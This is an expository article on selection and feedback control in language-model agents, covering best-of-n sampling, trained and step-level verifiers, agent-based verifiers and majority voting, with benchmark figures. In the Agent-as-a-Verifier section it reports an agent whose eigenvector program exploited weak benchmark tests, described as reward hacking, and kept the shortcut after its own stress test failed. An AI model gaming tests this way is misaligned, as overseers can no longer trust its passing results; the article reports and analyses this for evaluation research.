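# Feedback control and search in language-model agents

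## Two kinds of optimization and how a language-model system can use them

A language model is a neural network that takes in a text and predicts how it continues. By repeatedly adding its predictions to the text, it can write essays, proofs and computer programs. When other software carries out the commands it writes, it can also edit files, query databases or run machines. Such systems often get a task wrong on the first try, and there are two broad ways to improve their results without retraining the network. The system can produce several answers and keep the best one, which is called selection, or follow a single course of action and correct it as results come in, which is called control. An aircraft designer who tests forty model wings in a wind tunnel and builds one of them is using selection, and the rejected designs harm nobody. A pilot landing in a crosswind is using control, and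 each correction affects the actual landing.

The terms "selection" and "control" come from the theory of agents. In *Selection vs Control*, Abram Demski (2019) argued that people use the word "optimizer" for two different things and go wrong when they mix them up. The argument was directly aimed at *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a paper from the same year that reserved the word for systems that search internally. Demski offered no formal definition and worked from examples.

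### Options tried and paths taken

Simulated annealing, a standard method for problems such as laying out a circuit board, is a typical example of selection. The program builds a complete layout, scores it, changes something, and scores the new version. It repeats this for perhaps millions of rounds before it outputs a single layout. In principle, it could build any layout. A layout's score does not depend on which layouts came earlier, and only the layout the program outputs matters.

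A heat-seeking missile is the standard example of control. It has only one flight, and the outcome is known only when it is too late to correct course, so the missile has to steer by partial signals from its sensors, such as the hot spot drifting to the left. Each turn of its fins changes both where it is and what it can still reach. A thermostat is also a control system because it measures the room's temperature and switches the heater on when the room is too cold.

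The difference matters when measuring how much optimization has occurred. A common proposal, due to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, measures how small a target the process hit within a space of possibilities. If only one option in 1,024 would have been as good, the process did ten bits of optimization, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024. This is straightforward for simulated annealing, because the space and the scoring rule are written down and a random layout serves as the baseline. It is harder for the missile, because the space consists of flights that never happened, and someone has to decide which of them count and what an unguided missile would have done. Even the goal may have to be guessed, since a controller need not represent it internally.

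Demski then looked for a single feature that separates selection from control, but found exceptions to every candidate. Quality of feedback doesn't separate them, because a thermostat with a perfect thermometer is still a controller, and many search algorithms work from noisy scores. A process also doesn't qualify as selection just because earlier choices leave later options unchanged. A gambler facing a row of slot machines with unknown odds has the same options at every pull, yet Demski counts this as control because the gambler wins or loses money each time. This example suggests a third criterion, which Demski liked best, that only the end result counts in selection, while every outcome along the way also counts in control. Natural selection is a counterexample, because it has no separate trial phase and still looks like selection.

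For language-model systems, the third criterion is the most useful, despite its trouble with evolution. An engineer can apply it by checking whether anything in the world stays changed after the system tries something and drops it.

The two kinds of optimization are ends of a continuum. When checking an option takes almost no resources, a system can check them all and output the best. As checking takes more resources, the system can check fewer options, until it has to commit to one and adjust as it goes.

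### Each inside the other

A chess program is a controller because it plays a real game in which it cannot take moves back. Before each move, it examines many possible continuations and compares them, which is selection. Demski calls putting a search inside a controller the best known way to build powerful controllers. Such a system can be judged by how well the search picks moves within its model of the world and by how well the whole system does in the actual world. In chess, these two measures stay close because the rules perfectly model what each move does. A program that operates a website has no perfect model of what its actions do, so the two measures can diverge.

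*When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents* (2026) describes Causal Compose, a system in which a language model proposes an action and a separate causal model checks whether the action's preconditions hold and predicts its effects. If a precondition is missing or the predicted effects conflict, the system revises the action. Otherwise it carries out the action, subtracts the predicted state from the observed one, and uses the difference in its next decision. The search is minimal, since the system considers one proposal at a time and checks only whether it passes. It is still selection, because the system rejects failing proposals before carrying them out.

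Feedback control can also be nested inside search. A search has to decide which option to examine next, and it cannot recover the computing time each examination uses. If it examines options in a wasteful order, it may exhaust its computing budget before finding an answer. In this sense, the search itself follows a single path and steers toward finding a good option quickly. Some algorithms also build a model of where the good options probably lie.

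A search can also produce a controller. In *From Language Models to Control Policies* (2026), a language model writes the control program for an industrial process with several passes, and the finished program contains no language model. In each round, the model drafts three strategies in plain language, picks one, and turns it into code, with up to three attempts at repair if the code crashes. The system then runs the code on eight test scenarios and returns a detailed breakdown of the results for the next round. The method therefore combines a choice among drafts with two correction loops, a small one within each round and a larger one across rounds.

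### A fact about the system, or about the description

With this much nesting, the distinction may not sort systems at all, a doubt Demski also raised. If we judge a selection process from outside, by how its single output fares in the world, we treat it as a controller that acts only once. Looking inside a controller for beliefs, goals and plans comes close to treating it as a selector. The two words may therefore name two kinds of analysis, both of which can apply to a chess program. Demski ended the essay "still somewhat confused".

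Adam Shimi, another writer on AI alignment, responded to the doubt by drawing the distinction differently. A review collected in *adamShimi's 2019 Reviews* distinguishes internal optimization, which is roughly Demski's selection, from external optimization, which is behaviour that looks optimized to an observer, whatever produces it. For external optimization, Shimi relies on Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization*, which defines an optimizing system as one that tends toward a small set of target states from a wide range of starting points, and keeps doing so when disturbed. One of Flint's examples is a program that computes the square root of two by repeated small corrections. It still arrives at 1.414 if someone overwrites its current estimate halfway through. Another is a building crew that puts a wall back up after someone removes it at night.

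Shimi's version lets an observer test the external half without examining the system's internals. The internal half is harder to test, partly because nobody has settled what counts as search. In a later essay, *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles*, Demski describes a continuum that starts with brute-force search through every option. Next come searches with shortcuts, methods such as Newton's that converge on an answer in a few steps, calculus, which needs no trial and error, decision trees, and finally a table of memorized answers. Demski declines to say where on this continuum search ends.

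The difficulty is mild for software that surrounds a language model, because the code shows how many candidates there are, what scores them, and what happens to the ones that aren't chosen. The network itself has no such code to read.

### What the language model contributes

The network works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A small program then samples a token, drawing it at random according to these probabilities, and appends it to the text. Because the draw is random, asking the same question eight times can produce eight different answers, and every method that compares answers depends on this variation.

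A model can also write text for its own use before it answers. This text, called the chain of thought, may contain intermediate calculations, plans and revisions. Developers now strengthen it with reinforcement learning. The model attempts problems whose solutions a program can verify, and training makes the kinds of text that led to correct solutions more likely. A model that has learned in this way to write a long chain of thought is called a reasoning model.

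*Optimisation* (Douglas, 2026) makes a distinction close to Demski's, between behaviour that some process has selected for its results and behaviour that comes from predicting results. It classes ordinary neural-network training as selection. A commenter objected that such training repeatedly adjusts one network rather than choosing from a pool of candidates. Another replied that it chooses among all the small adjustments available. The objection is weaker for reinforcement learning on checkable answers, which generates a pool of attempts and favours the ones that pass. Douglas's practical warning holds either way. Selection can produce competent behaviour that doesn't come from planning, and such behaviour may transfer poorly to new situations.

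Two more parts come from outside the network. A tool is any program the model can call, such as a search engine or a command line. A verifier is anything that checks or scores a candidate, such as a set of unit tests, a proof checker, or a second network trained to predict which answers are right.

### One bug, four designs

One example is a short function that should return the median of a list of numbers but fails two of its twelve tests. It returns 3 instead of 2.5 for the list 1, 2, 3, 4, and it crashes on an empty list. It also wrongly sorts the caller's own list as a side effect, which no test covers.

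In single-pass generation, the model reads the function and the error report and writes one new version. The system doesn't score this repair, which takes effect whether or not it works. Planning a longer sequence of actions in advance doesn't change this. The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) uses the control engineering term "open-loop" for any agent that chooses its whole sequence of actions from the first observation. HuggingGPT, an older system that plans all its tool calls from the user's request, is one example.

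An agent loop edits the file and runs the tests. The first edit averages the wrong pair of numbers, and a test fails because it expected 2.5 and got 3.5. The model shifts the index, and the even-length test passes. It then adds a check for empty lists, all twelve tests pass, and it stops. Each edit changes the file immediately and builds on the previous one, and the tests score the file after each change. This is harmless in a scratch folder, but if one of the commands had emptied a live database, running more tests would not have restored the data.

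Best-of-8 makes eight separate attempts to fix the broken function, starting from the original each time. Each version goes into its own copy of the project, the system runs the tests on all eight, and only the version that passes the most tests reaches the real project. If a single attempt is right three times in ten, the chance that at least one of eight is right is 1 − 0.7⁸, or about 94%. But no version benefits from another's error message, and the tests have to distinguish the right version from the wrong ones. If two versions pass all twelve tests and one of them still scrambles the caller's list, the system can only choose between them at random.

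Tree search scores unfinished work to decide which version to extend. For example, the model proposes three first edits, which pass 11, 11 and 9 tests. The search picks one of the leaders and asks for three further edits to it. If none of those passes 12 tests, it goes back and extends the other leader. In a variant called Monte Carlo tree search, the score of each later version also updates the scores of the versions it was built from, so the search tries more edits on promising branches. Again, the edits affect only copies until the search returns one result. The weakness of tree search is that the score of an unfinished version can mislead, since the version that passes 9 tests may be a clean rewrite that is one line short of correct.

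Flint's test, which here means deleting a line of the repair while the system is still working, groups the systems differently. The agent loop detects the deletion at the next test run and restores the line. Best-of-8 discards the damaged copy if the deletion happens before the final selection, but it would not detect a later one. Tree search gives the damaged branch a lower score and explores other branches. Single-pass generation cannot detect the deletion at any point, though the repair it wrote may have been perfect.

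Real systems mix these designs. Rombaut (2026) read the source code of 13 open-source coding agents for *Inside the Scaffold* and found designs ranging from a fixed pipeline to full Monte Carlo tree search. Seven were built mainly around an act-and-observe loop, and 11 of the 13 combined two or more basic patterns. The sample leaves out closed products such as Claude Code, and its agents first appeared between June 2023 and March 2025, so it is better evidence of how designs fit together than of what the leading products do today.

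### Four levels

A system can combine selection and control by having eight agents each work on the median function in a separate copy of the code, then keeping the copy that passes the most tests. Choosing among the copies is selection, while each agent's work on its own copy is control.

| Level | Candidates | Source of the score | What the choice changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token | Every token in the vocabulary | The network's own probabilities | All later text builds on it |
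| One chain of thought | Any repairs the model writes out and compares | The model's own judgement | Only the resulting answer or action leaves the text |
| One agent run | Usually one action at a time | Test results, after the action | The files in that copy |
| A group of runs | Eight finished copies | The tests | The real project |

The bottom row is plain selection and the row above it is plain control. At the token level, the network computes a probability for each of many options in one pass, without trying any of them out, so the process only looks like selection. Writing resembles the missile's flight in that a token can't be taken back once it is in the text, but the model receives no new information from outside as it writes.

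Chain of thought is the hardest case to classify. If a model writes down three possible repairs, finds fault with two and submits the third, the process fits the definition of selection, with the model as its own verifier. But all of this happens in a single sequence of tokens, and the text alone does not prove that the comparison determined which repair the model submitted.

A single agent run can switch between search and control partway through. If an agent saves a file, tries an edit, sees the tests fail and restores the saved copy, the edit becomes a rejected candidate in a search. If the agent can't undo its actions, as when it sends emails, the same trial and error is control at every step.

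The answer also depends on which part counts as the controller. In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) assign that role to the harness, the software that feeds the model its context, passes on tool results and decides when to retry. On their account the model is open-loop, because it retains nothing between steps beyond what the harness shows it. They report that Claude Opus 4.5 went from 45.9% to 55.4% on a benchmark of software repairs when only the harness changed. This is good evidence that the harness matters, but it doesn't settle which part does the controlling. In a missile, the controller is the part that turns sensor readings into fin movements. In the median example, the model was the part that turned "expected 2.5, got 3.5" into a corrected index, though there would have been no loop without the harness to carry that message.

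## Benchmark experiments on choosing among samples with a verifier

Best-of-n, the method that made eight separate repairs of the median function, is the simplest way to select among a language model's samples. Its success depends on how often the model produces a correct answer and how reliably the verifier picks it out. Experiments can measure the two separately, and since 2021 they have mostly found that picking out the correct answer is harder than producing one.

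### The procedure and its arithmetic

The procedure has four steps:

1. Sample n answers to the same question.
2. Run the verifier on every answer.
3. Return the answer with the highest score or, if the verifier only accepts or rejects, any answer it accepted.
4. Discard the rest.

Suppose a model answers a question correctly with probability p on each independent attempt. The chance that at least one of n attempts is correct is then 1−(1−p)ⁿ. Researchers call this chance coverage, or pass@k for k samples. With p = 0.1 and n = 20, coverage is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 0.88. A perfect verifier would select a correct answer whenever the samples included one, so the final answer would be correct about 88% of the time.

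Now suppose the checker accepts every right answer but also a share f of the wrong ones. An attempt is right and accepted with probability p, and wrong but accepted with probability (1−p)f, so an accepted answer is right with probability p/(p+(1−p)f). If p = 0.1 and f = 0.05, this is 0.1/(0.1+0.045), or about 0.69.

The number of samples does not appear in this formula because each additional sample adds right and wrong accepted answers in the same proportion. Drawing more samples only makes it more likely that the checker accepts something. With 20 samples, the checker accepts an answer 96% of the time, so the system returns a right answer in 66% of cases, a wrong one in 30% and nothing in 4%. Unlimited sampling would raise the 66% only to 69%. A checker that accepted half as many wrong answers would raise that limit to 82%. On a harder question, where p is 0.01, only 17% of the answers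 accepted by the original checker are right.

### Verifiers trained on answers and on steps

In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI trained a network to check solutions. They collected 8,500 grade-school word problems, the GSM8K dataset, and set about 1,000 aside for testing. They trained a GPT-3 model on the rest, sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, and labelled each solution right or wrong by its final answer alone. They then trained a second model, the verifier, to predict those labels. At test time, the first model wrote 100 solutions per problem, and the system returned the one the verifier rated most likely to be right.

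The generator and verifier, with 6 billion parameters each, slightly outperformed a 175-billion-parameter model that answered once. Adding the verifier improved performance about as much as a thirtyfold increase in model size, but it gave no benefit when training sets were small.

Cobbe and colleagues trained the generator for only two passes over its problems. More passes kept improving its single best guess but made its samples more alike, so fewer problems had a correct answer among 100 samples. A model tuned to answer well once can therefore be a poor source of candidates. A large generator with a small verifier also did much better than a small generator with a large verifier, which led them to suspect that the verifier often relied on coarse cues more than on checking the reasoning.

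Accuracy rose up to about 400 solutions per problem and then fell. The formula above allows a plateau but no fall, because it describes a checker that accepts or rejects. When a system instead returns the top-scoring answer, each additional wrong solution increases the chance that the verifier badly overrates one and the system returns it. This was an early case of over-optimizing a learned score.

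A verifier trained on final answers also learns to approve solutions that reach the right answer by faulty reasoning. For *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had people label each step instead. The dataset, PRM800K, has 800,000 step labels from 75,000 solutions. To make better use of the labellers' time, the researchers gave them wrong solutions that the current verifier rated highly, since it must have misjudged at least one step in each.

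A verifier trained this way is a process reward model. It estimates the probability that each step is correct, and the solution's score is the product of these probabilities. Ten steps at 0.99 each give a score of 0.90, but if one of them drops to 0.2, the score falls to 0.18.

For the main test, Lightman and colleagues used a generator built on GPT-4 to sample 1,860 solutions to each of 500 problems from MATH, a set of competition problems. Choosing by step scores solved 78.2% of them. A verifier trained on final answers did only slightly better than majority voting, which returns the most frequent answer. Step scoring led both by more as the number of samples grew. On recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 samples per question, step scoring reached 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for the verifier trained on final answers and 61.3% for majority voting.

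The two verifiers had been trained on different solutions, so the difference in their results could not be attributed to the kind of label alone. The researchers therefore trained smaller verifiers on identical solutions, using the large process reward model in place of human labellers. Step labels again gave better results, at every amount of data tested.

Human labels are expensive, so later work has looked for substitutes. Math-Shepherd (2023), as described in *LeanPRM* (2026), rates a step by how often continuations from it reach the correct answer. *LeanPRM* instead uses labels from Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, to train a verifier that reads ordinary mathematical prose. Such step-rating verifiers, called process reward models, may not generalize well to new material. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites findings that they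 typically fail on problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH, and do worse than language models prompted to criticize each step.

### Coverage outgrew the ability to choose

Cobbe and Lightman mostly reported how often the verifier picked a right answer. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) also measured coverage, the share of problems with at least one right answer among the samples, using up to 10,000 samples per problem. They estimated coverage for smaller sample sizes from the stored answers instead of rerunning the experiment. If C of a problem's N stored answers are right, the share of all groups of k answers that contain at least one right answer is 1 − (N−C choose k)/(N choose k). With two right answers among ten, for example, 53% of the groups of three contain at least one. Averaging this share over all problems gives the estimated coverage for k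 samples.

Coverage kept rising as the number of samples grew over four orders of magnitude, often by a similar amount for each tenfold increase. The formula predicts a much faster rise for a single question with p = 0.1, to 99.99% within 90 samples. Coverage rises more slowly on a benchmark because it also includes questions that the model answers correctly only once in thousands of attempts. On a set of competitive programming problems, the coverage of the small model Gemma-2B rose from 0.02% with one sample to 7.1% with 10,000. The Pythia models solved none of those problems with any number of samples tested.

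The method also worked when each sample was a whole agent run. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real bug reports from software projects, a DeepSeek model that could navigate and edit the code solved 15.9% of the issues in one run. When it ran 250 times independently on each issue, at least one run succeeded on 56% of them, while the best system at the time solved 43% in a single attempt. Five runs of the DeepSeek model also solved more issues than one run of GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at less than a third of the price.

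The 56% figure measures coverage, which equals the success rate only if something can identify the successful run. In this experiment the benchmark's own tests did that, but they were not fully reliable. Brown and colleagues found that the tests could give different results on the same code for 11.3% of the issues. In the programming contest data, 35 of 122 problems had supposedly correct reference solutions that failed the tests.

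Where no such tests existed, taking more samples hardly improved the choice of answer. On 128 MATH problems, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's coverage rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.44% with 10,000, at which point all but two problems had a correct answer among the samples. Brown and colleagues tried choosing by majority vote, by a reward model, and by a vote weighted by the reward model. Over the same range, the method that improved most went from answering 40.50% of the problems correctly to 41.41%.

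Even the rare right answers usually came with sound reasoning that a verifier could have recognized. To test whether these answers were lucky guesses, the researchers read 105 chains of thought that had led to right answers on GSM8K. More than 90% were sound, and most were sound even on problems that the model got right less than a tenth of the time. The verifiers of 2024 still failed to identify them.

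### Checkers that accept wrong programs

In programming, tests can replace a learned judge. But if the same tests are used to choose a program and grade it, every wrong program that passes them counts as a success. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) chose programs with the original tests from HumanEval and MBPP, two benchmarks of short Python tasks, and graded them with much larger hidden test suites.

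Many programs passed the original tests but failed the second set. One task was to return the positive numbers in a list, and a model's solution also rounded them down to integers. The solution passed the original tests because they contained only integers.

Weaker models more often produced false positives, meaning incorrect programs that passed the tests. This undercuts the hope that a weak model could match a strong one by drawing many cheap samples. If the weak model's accepted programs are right less often than the strong model's first attempts, no number of samples will bring it to the strong model's accuracy. Stroebl and colleagues found this to be true of several models compared with GPT-4o. Most of the effect came from tasks with poor tests.

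They also asked how many attempts are worthwhile when a wrong program does harm. A correct program earned one point, a wrong program that passed lost a set number of points, and a task with no passing program scored zero. When the penalty was four points, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models in the main comparison, even with no penalty for computation.

An accompanying mathematical model explains why late successes are less trustworthy. It uses values measured for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval. The model succeeds 87% of the time on easy tasks, which make up 58% of the total, and 13% of the time on hard ones. The tests accept every right program and a quarter of the wrong ones. Each rejection is evidence that the task is hard, and the odds on the next attempt shift accordingly:

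| Attempt, if all earlier ones failed the tests | Chance that the task is hard | Chance of a right program that passes | Chance of a wrong program that passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 42% | 56% | 11% |
| Second | 83% | 26% | 19% |
| Third | 97% | 15% | 21% |

By the third attempt, a program that passes is more likely to be wrong than right. The system should stop after two attempts if a false positive does as much harm as a correct program does good, and should make no attempts if a false positive does ten times that harm.

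The ceiling formula holds for one question at a time, and the table shows the error that comes from applying it to a benchmark average. For the average success rate of 56%, the formula predicts that 84% of accepted programs are right. For easy and hard tasks separately, it gives 96% and 37%, so a system that resamples until something passes ends up right on 72% of tasks. Most of the false positives occur on the hard tasks, which the average does not show separately.

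These experiments used older models and tests written by people, so their numbers are out of date. The ceiling still applies, because it follows from f being above zero. Proof checkers are the main exception, since any proof they accept is valid and more samples can only help.

### Models that check their own answers

In *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025) used Gemini 1.5 Pro to both write and check answers, without tests or a trained reward model. The model wrote 200 answers to each question and examined each answer 50 times. In each examination, it rewrote the answer as a theorem with lemmas and proofs, looked for errors, and judged whether the answer was correct. The answer's score was the share of examinations that judged it correct. If the top three scores were nearly equal and the answers differed, the model compared each pair 100 times at the points where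 their reasoning diverged.

| Benchmark | One answer | Most common of 200 | Best of 200 by self-checking | o1-preview, one answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, Exam II | 1 of 15 | 4 of 15 | 8 of 15 | 7 of 15 |
| MATH | 426 of 500 | 460 of 500 | 467 of 500 | 428 of 500 |
| LiveBench Math | 104 of 200 | 118 of 200 | 135 of 200 | 131 of 200 |
| LiveBench Reasoning | 63 of 140 | 75 of 140 | 97 of 140 | 95 of 140 |

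Choosing answers by self-check score clearly beats choosing the most common answer on three of the four benchmarks. On one problem from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, 124 of the 200 sampled answers were 1, and only one was the correct answer, 601. The correct answer scored 0.98 in the self-checks, compared with 0.36 for the most common one.

The lead over o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, is weaker evidence because each figure comes from a single run and o1-preview's scores come from published results. When Zhao and colleagues tested o1-preview themselves, it scored 26% on AIME instead of the published 44%, but 77% on LiveBench Reasoning instead of 67%, which would put o1-preview ahead on that benchmark.

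Judging also became more accurate as the number of candidates grew, even though a larger pool contains more wrong answers that could mislead the judge. The researchers looked only at questions where at least one candidate was right, and they kept the number of checks per answer constant. They attribute the improvement to larger pools being more likely to contain a right answer with a clean argument, which is easier to verify. Cobbe and colleagues instead saw accuracy decline as candidates were added, but that decline began at around 400 samples, and this experiment stopped at 200.

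In a summary for the ICML conference, Zhao and colleagues contrast the result with the common belief that selection needs specially trained reward models. However, the models of the time were poor judges without careful prompting. The researchers tested them on hard cases left over from their experiments, where random guessing would catch 20% of the wrong answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet caught 22.5%, GPT-4o caught 31%, and o1-preview, a reasoning model, caught 68.8%.

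The full procedure would also have been expensive, using about 130 million tokens, or $650, for a single AIME question. Discarding weak candidates early reduced the cost to about $200, and using a smaller model as the checker reduced it to $12.

### Judging candidates together

Zhao and colleagues compared candidates with each other only to break ties. Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers*, built the comparison into the verifier. For up to 64 solutions to the same problem, the verifier takes the generator's internal activations at the tokens of each final answer, combines them in one small added network layer, and outputs the probability that each answer is right. Agreement between solutions can then raise or lower a score by an amount the verifier learned in training.

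On problems from the AMC12, another American competition, the verifier picked a correct answer from 64 candidates 58.7% of the time, compared with 55.2% for the best competing verifier, a process reward model with 7 billion parameters. The same design trained on one solution at a time was no better than a much simpler baseline, which is good evidence that the gain came from evaluating the candidates together. The advantage was consistent only with 16 or more candidates. The tests covered only mathematics and mostly used a small generator with 1.5 billion parameters. The method also needs access to the generator's activations.

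Because the verifier takes only milliseconds, it can also score provisional answers while the solutions are still in progress. Kim and colleagues stopped all 64 solutions as soon as one provisional answer passed a threshold, and on MATH they matched the best accuracy of the competing verifiers in about half the time. The system still keeps only one candidate, but the length of the search now depends on feedback from the search, which is an element of control.

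### Agent loops inside the selection step

All the learned verifiers described so far judge a candidate by what it contains. This is a serious limit when the candidate is an agent's work on a computer, because the agent's record may leave out the file needed to judge that work. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with an earlier system in which a language model scores each run from its record. On 180 runs, 139 of the scores fell between 0.45 and 0.55, so the choice among runs often depended on differences of a few hundredths.

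Their own verifier is a group of language-model agents. One agent derives the requirements from the task description without seeing the candidate's work, so that a candidate cannot narrow its goal to passing the tests it was given. Other agents propose a check for each requirement, run it on a copy of the finished files, and review whether the result is conclusive, ordering a rerun if necessary. An ordinary program then combines the findings into a verdict, ranging from "refuted" to "verified".

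The test used 89 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.1, with five recorded runs for each. On 53 tasks, all five runs passed or all five failed, so the choice made no difference. With the same underlying model, the agent verifier picked a passing run on 30 of the remaining 36 tasks, and the score-based system did so on 24. The score-based system's best published configuration reached about 28.

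The margin may be somewhat inflated, because a task counted as solved if any of the top-ranked runs passed, and a scale with only a few verdicts produces more ties than decimal scores do. Investigation also introduced errors of its own. In two of the six misses, the verifier rejected the only passing run because it read a requirement too literally, and in two others it could not run the decisive check.

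In one case the verifier contradicted the benchmark. The task was to compute the largest eigenvalue of a small matrix and the corresponding eigenvector faster than a standard library. One run's program used a shortcut for two-by-two matrices and received full marks. The agent verifier tried 4,083 matrices and found one, with entries of very different sizes, for which the program returned a wrong eigenvector. The benchmark missed the error because its correctness tests used only one random matrix of each size and its speed test didn't check the answers. Sun and colleagues call the program reward hacking. It could also be an ordinary numerical bug, though the agent kept the shortcut even after its own stress test had reported a failure of this kind.

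The system as a whole still performs selection, because it compares finished runs and keeps one. But the judge works by control, because it uses the result of each check to decide whether to run another. In a further experiment, Sun and colleagues put the same verifier in a single agent's loop, sending counterexamples to the agent while it was still working so that it could revise its answer. With this feedback, the agent solved 73 of 87 Terminal-Bench tasks, up from 63, and 11 of 12 research-level mathematics problems, up from 8. The runs with feedback took about ten times as long, and no comparison gave the agent without feedback the same extra time.

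Each candidate can also be the product of an agent loop, as in Brown's experiment on software repairs. *TRACE* (Zhou, Xiong and Tan, 2026) is a recent example, which chooses among the runs of agents that search the web. The experiment started with 16 finished runs per question. In each run, an agent made its own searches, read the results, and decided what to look for next. TRACE builds a graph of the searches and the documents they led to, linking runs that opened the same document, and a small network uses this graph to score each run's answer.

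Across three benchmarks of long searches, accuracy was 59.7% for a single run, 75.5% for majority voting over 16 runs, and 78.6% for TRACE. When Zhou and colleagues removed the links between runs, TRACE's accuracy fell to 72.7%, below that of majority voting. As in the work by Kim and colleagues, much of the benefit came from what the candidates had in common.

The selector in TRACE does not run an agent loop. In AggAgent, a rival method, a language-model agent looks through the finished runs with tools and writes a new answer. AggAgent reached only 68.9% on the same benchmarks, and on a set of shorter web questions it used 258 times as much computing as TRACE. An agent is therefore not always the better judge. AggAgent could only reread what the runs had recorded, while the agents in Sun's experiment could run the candidate's program and see what happened.

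Using agent loops as candidates also makes it harder to meet the definition of selection, which requires that only the chosen candidate have effects. Sixteen agents that only read web pages have almost no side effects, and terminal agents can each work in a separate container. But if the task involved sending an email, 16 runs would send 16 emails before the selector chose a candidate.

### The same candidates under different judges

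Most of these comparisons keep the candidates fixed and change only how they are judged. Brown and colleagues applied every selection method to the same stored answers, and Sun and colleagues scored runs that another group had released. Any difference in accuracy must then come from the judging, so this is a sound way to measure how much a verifier helps.

The benchmark results give little information about how the model produced each candidate. A program that passes its tests may be the first one the model thought of, or one it kept after drafting and rejecting others in its chain of thought, and the test results are the same either way. Zhao and colleagues raise the possibility that models trained to write long chains of thought do something like sampling and choosing internally. In their table, Gemini 1.5 Pro with 200 samples scored about as well as o1-preview with one. Two systems can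 reach the same score by different methods, so the match is no evidence that o1-preview was searching.

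## Majority voting as selection without a verifier

Best-of-n needs a verifier, and for many questions none exists. Majority voting needs no verifier because it chooses the most common answer among the samples. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method as self-consistency.

### Counting final answers

The model writes several separate chains of thought for the same question, 40 in the original experiments. A program extracts the final answer from each, for example the number after "The answer is", and discards the reasoning. The answer with the most votes wins, even if it has fewer than half of them. Wang and colleagues expected this to work because many lines of reasoning lead to the right answer, while mistaken ones should lead to various wrong answers.

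On GSM8K, voting raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% to 74.4%. The best earlier result, 55%, had required a fine-tuned GPT-3 and a trained verifier of the same size. Weak models gained less. The 20-billion-parameter UL2, for example, went from 4.1% to 7.3%. All these models are long out of date.

### What more votes converge to

Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question 40% of the time and its favourite wrong answer 25% of the time, with the rest scattered over many other answers. On a second question, the right answer comes up 30% of the time and one wrong answer 45%. The approximate chance that the vote is right is:

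| Samples | Right 40%, leading wrong answer 25% | Right 30%, leading wrong answer 45% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 30% |
| 20 | 80% | 21% |
| 100 | 97% | 4% |

Voting makes a model that is usually wrong on the first question almost always right. On the second question, it makes the model less accurate, even though at least one of 20 samples is correct 99.9% of the time.

Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, proved that the probability of the vote returning the model's most probable answer approaches one as the number of samples grows. Each sample is more likely to add a vote for that answer than for any given rival, so the answer's expected lead grows in proportion to the number of samples, while random fluctuations grow only with the square root. The chance that a given rival is ahead therefore falls toward zero, and if the number of possible answers is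 finite, so does the chance that any rival is ahead. Whether voting eventually succeeds depends only on whether the right answer is more probable than every wrong one.

When a benchmark mixes easy and hard questions, average accuracy can rise and then fall as votes are added. Chen and colleagues saw this with GPT-3.5 on 500 claims to fact-check, as they increased the number of votes from 2 to 1,000. In the simplest version of their model, each question has two possible answers. Suppose a single sample is right 85% of the time on easy questions, which make up 60% of the benchmark, and 40% of the time on hard ones. Overall accuracy is then 67% with one sample, 71% with five votes and 66% with 25, and it approaches 60% as the number of votes grows without limit. The first few votes gain more on the easy questions than they lose on the hard ones. Once nearly all the easy questions are right,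 more votes lower the average because accuracy on the hard questions keeps falling.

### Why the samples fail together

People often justify majority voting with Condorcet's eighteenth-century jury theorem. If every juror is right with the same probability above one half, and jurors err independently, a large enough jury is almost certain to reach the right verdict. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a version of this argument and adds that accuracy rises steadily with the number of samples. In the example above, however, the accuracy of voting has a limit of 60%, which is below the 67% accuracy of a single sample and far below the nearly 100% that the theorem would seem to imply.

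The samples are independent only once the question is fixed, when no sample affects another. They all come from the same network reading the same prompt, so a question that misleads one sample is likely to mislead the others. Across a benchmark, one wrong sample is therefore evidence that the other samples for the same question are wrong too. The theorem applies to each question separately, using the probability of a correct answer to that question rather than the average across the benchmark.

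Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, names several sources of shared error, including memorized shortcuts, common misconceptions, and a preference for options in certain positions. Shuffling the options confirmed that some of the agreement depended on position. The main test used GPQA Diamond, which consists of four-option, graduate-level science questions. When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's 50 samples per question agreed, their answer was wrong 48% of the time. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini agreed with itself less often but was about as accurate. The students who ran the experiment did not record the exact model versions, but a smaller rerun with fixed versions also found that the larger model agreed with itself more often at equal accuracy.

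Average accuracy can hide how often voting does harm. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) tested two small models without reasoning training, comparing a majority vote over 64 samples with a single sample on each of the 198 GPQA Diamond questions. Voting lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and on 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose by 3 to 4 points, because a minority of questions gained a great deal. Llama was barely better than guessing on this benchmark, so the Qwen result is more informative. Bahuguna also used agreement among the first few samples to decide when to vote, which saved samples but did not improve accuracy.

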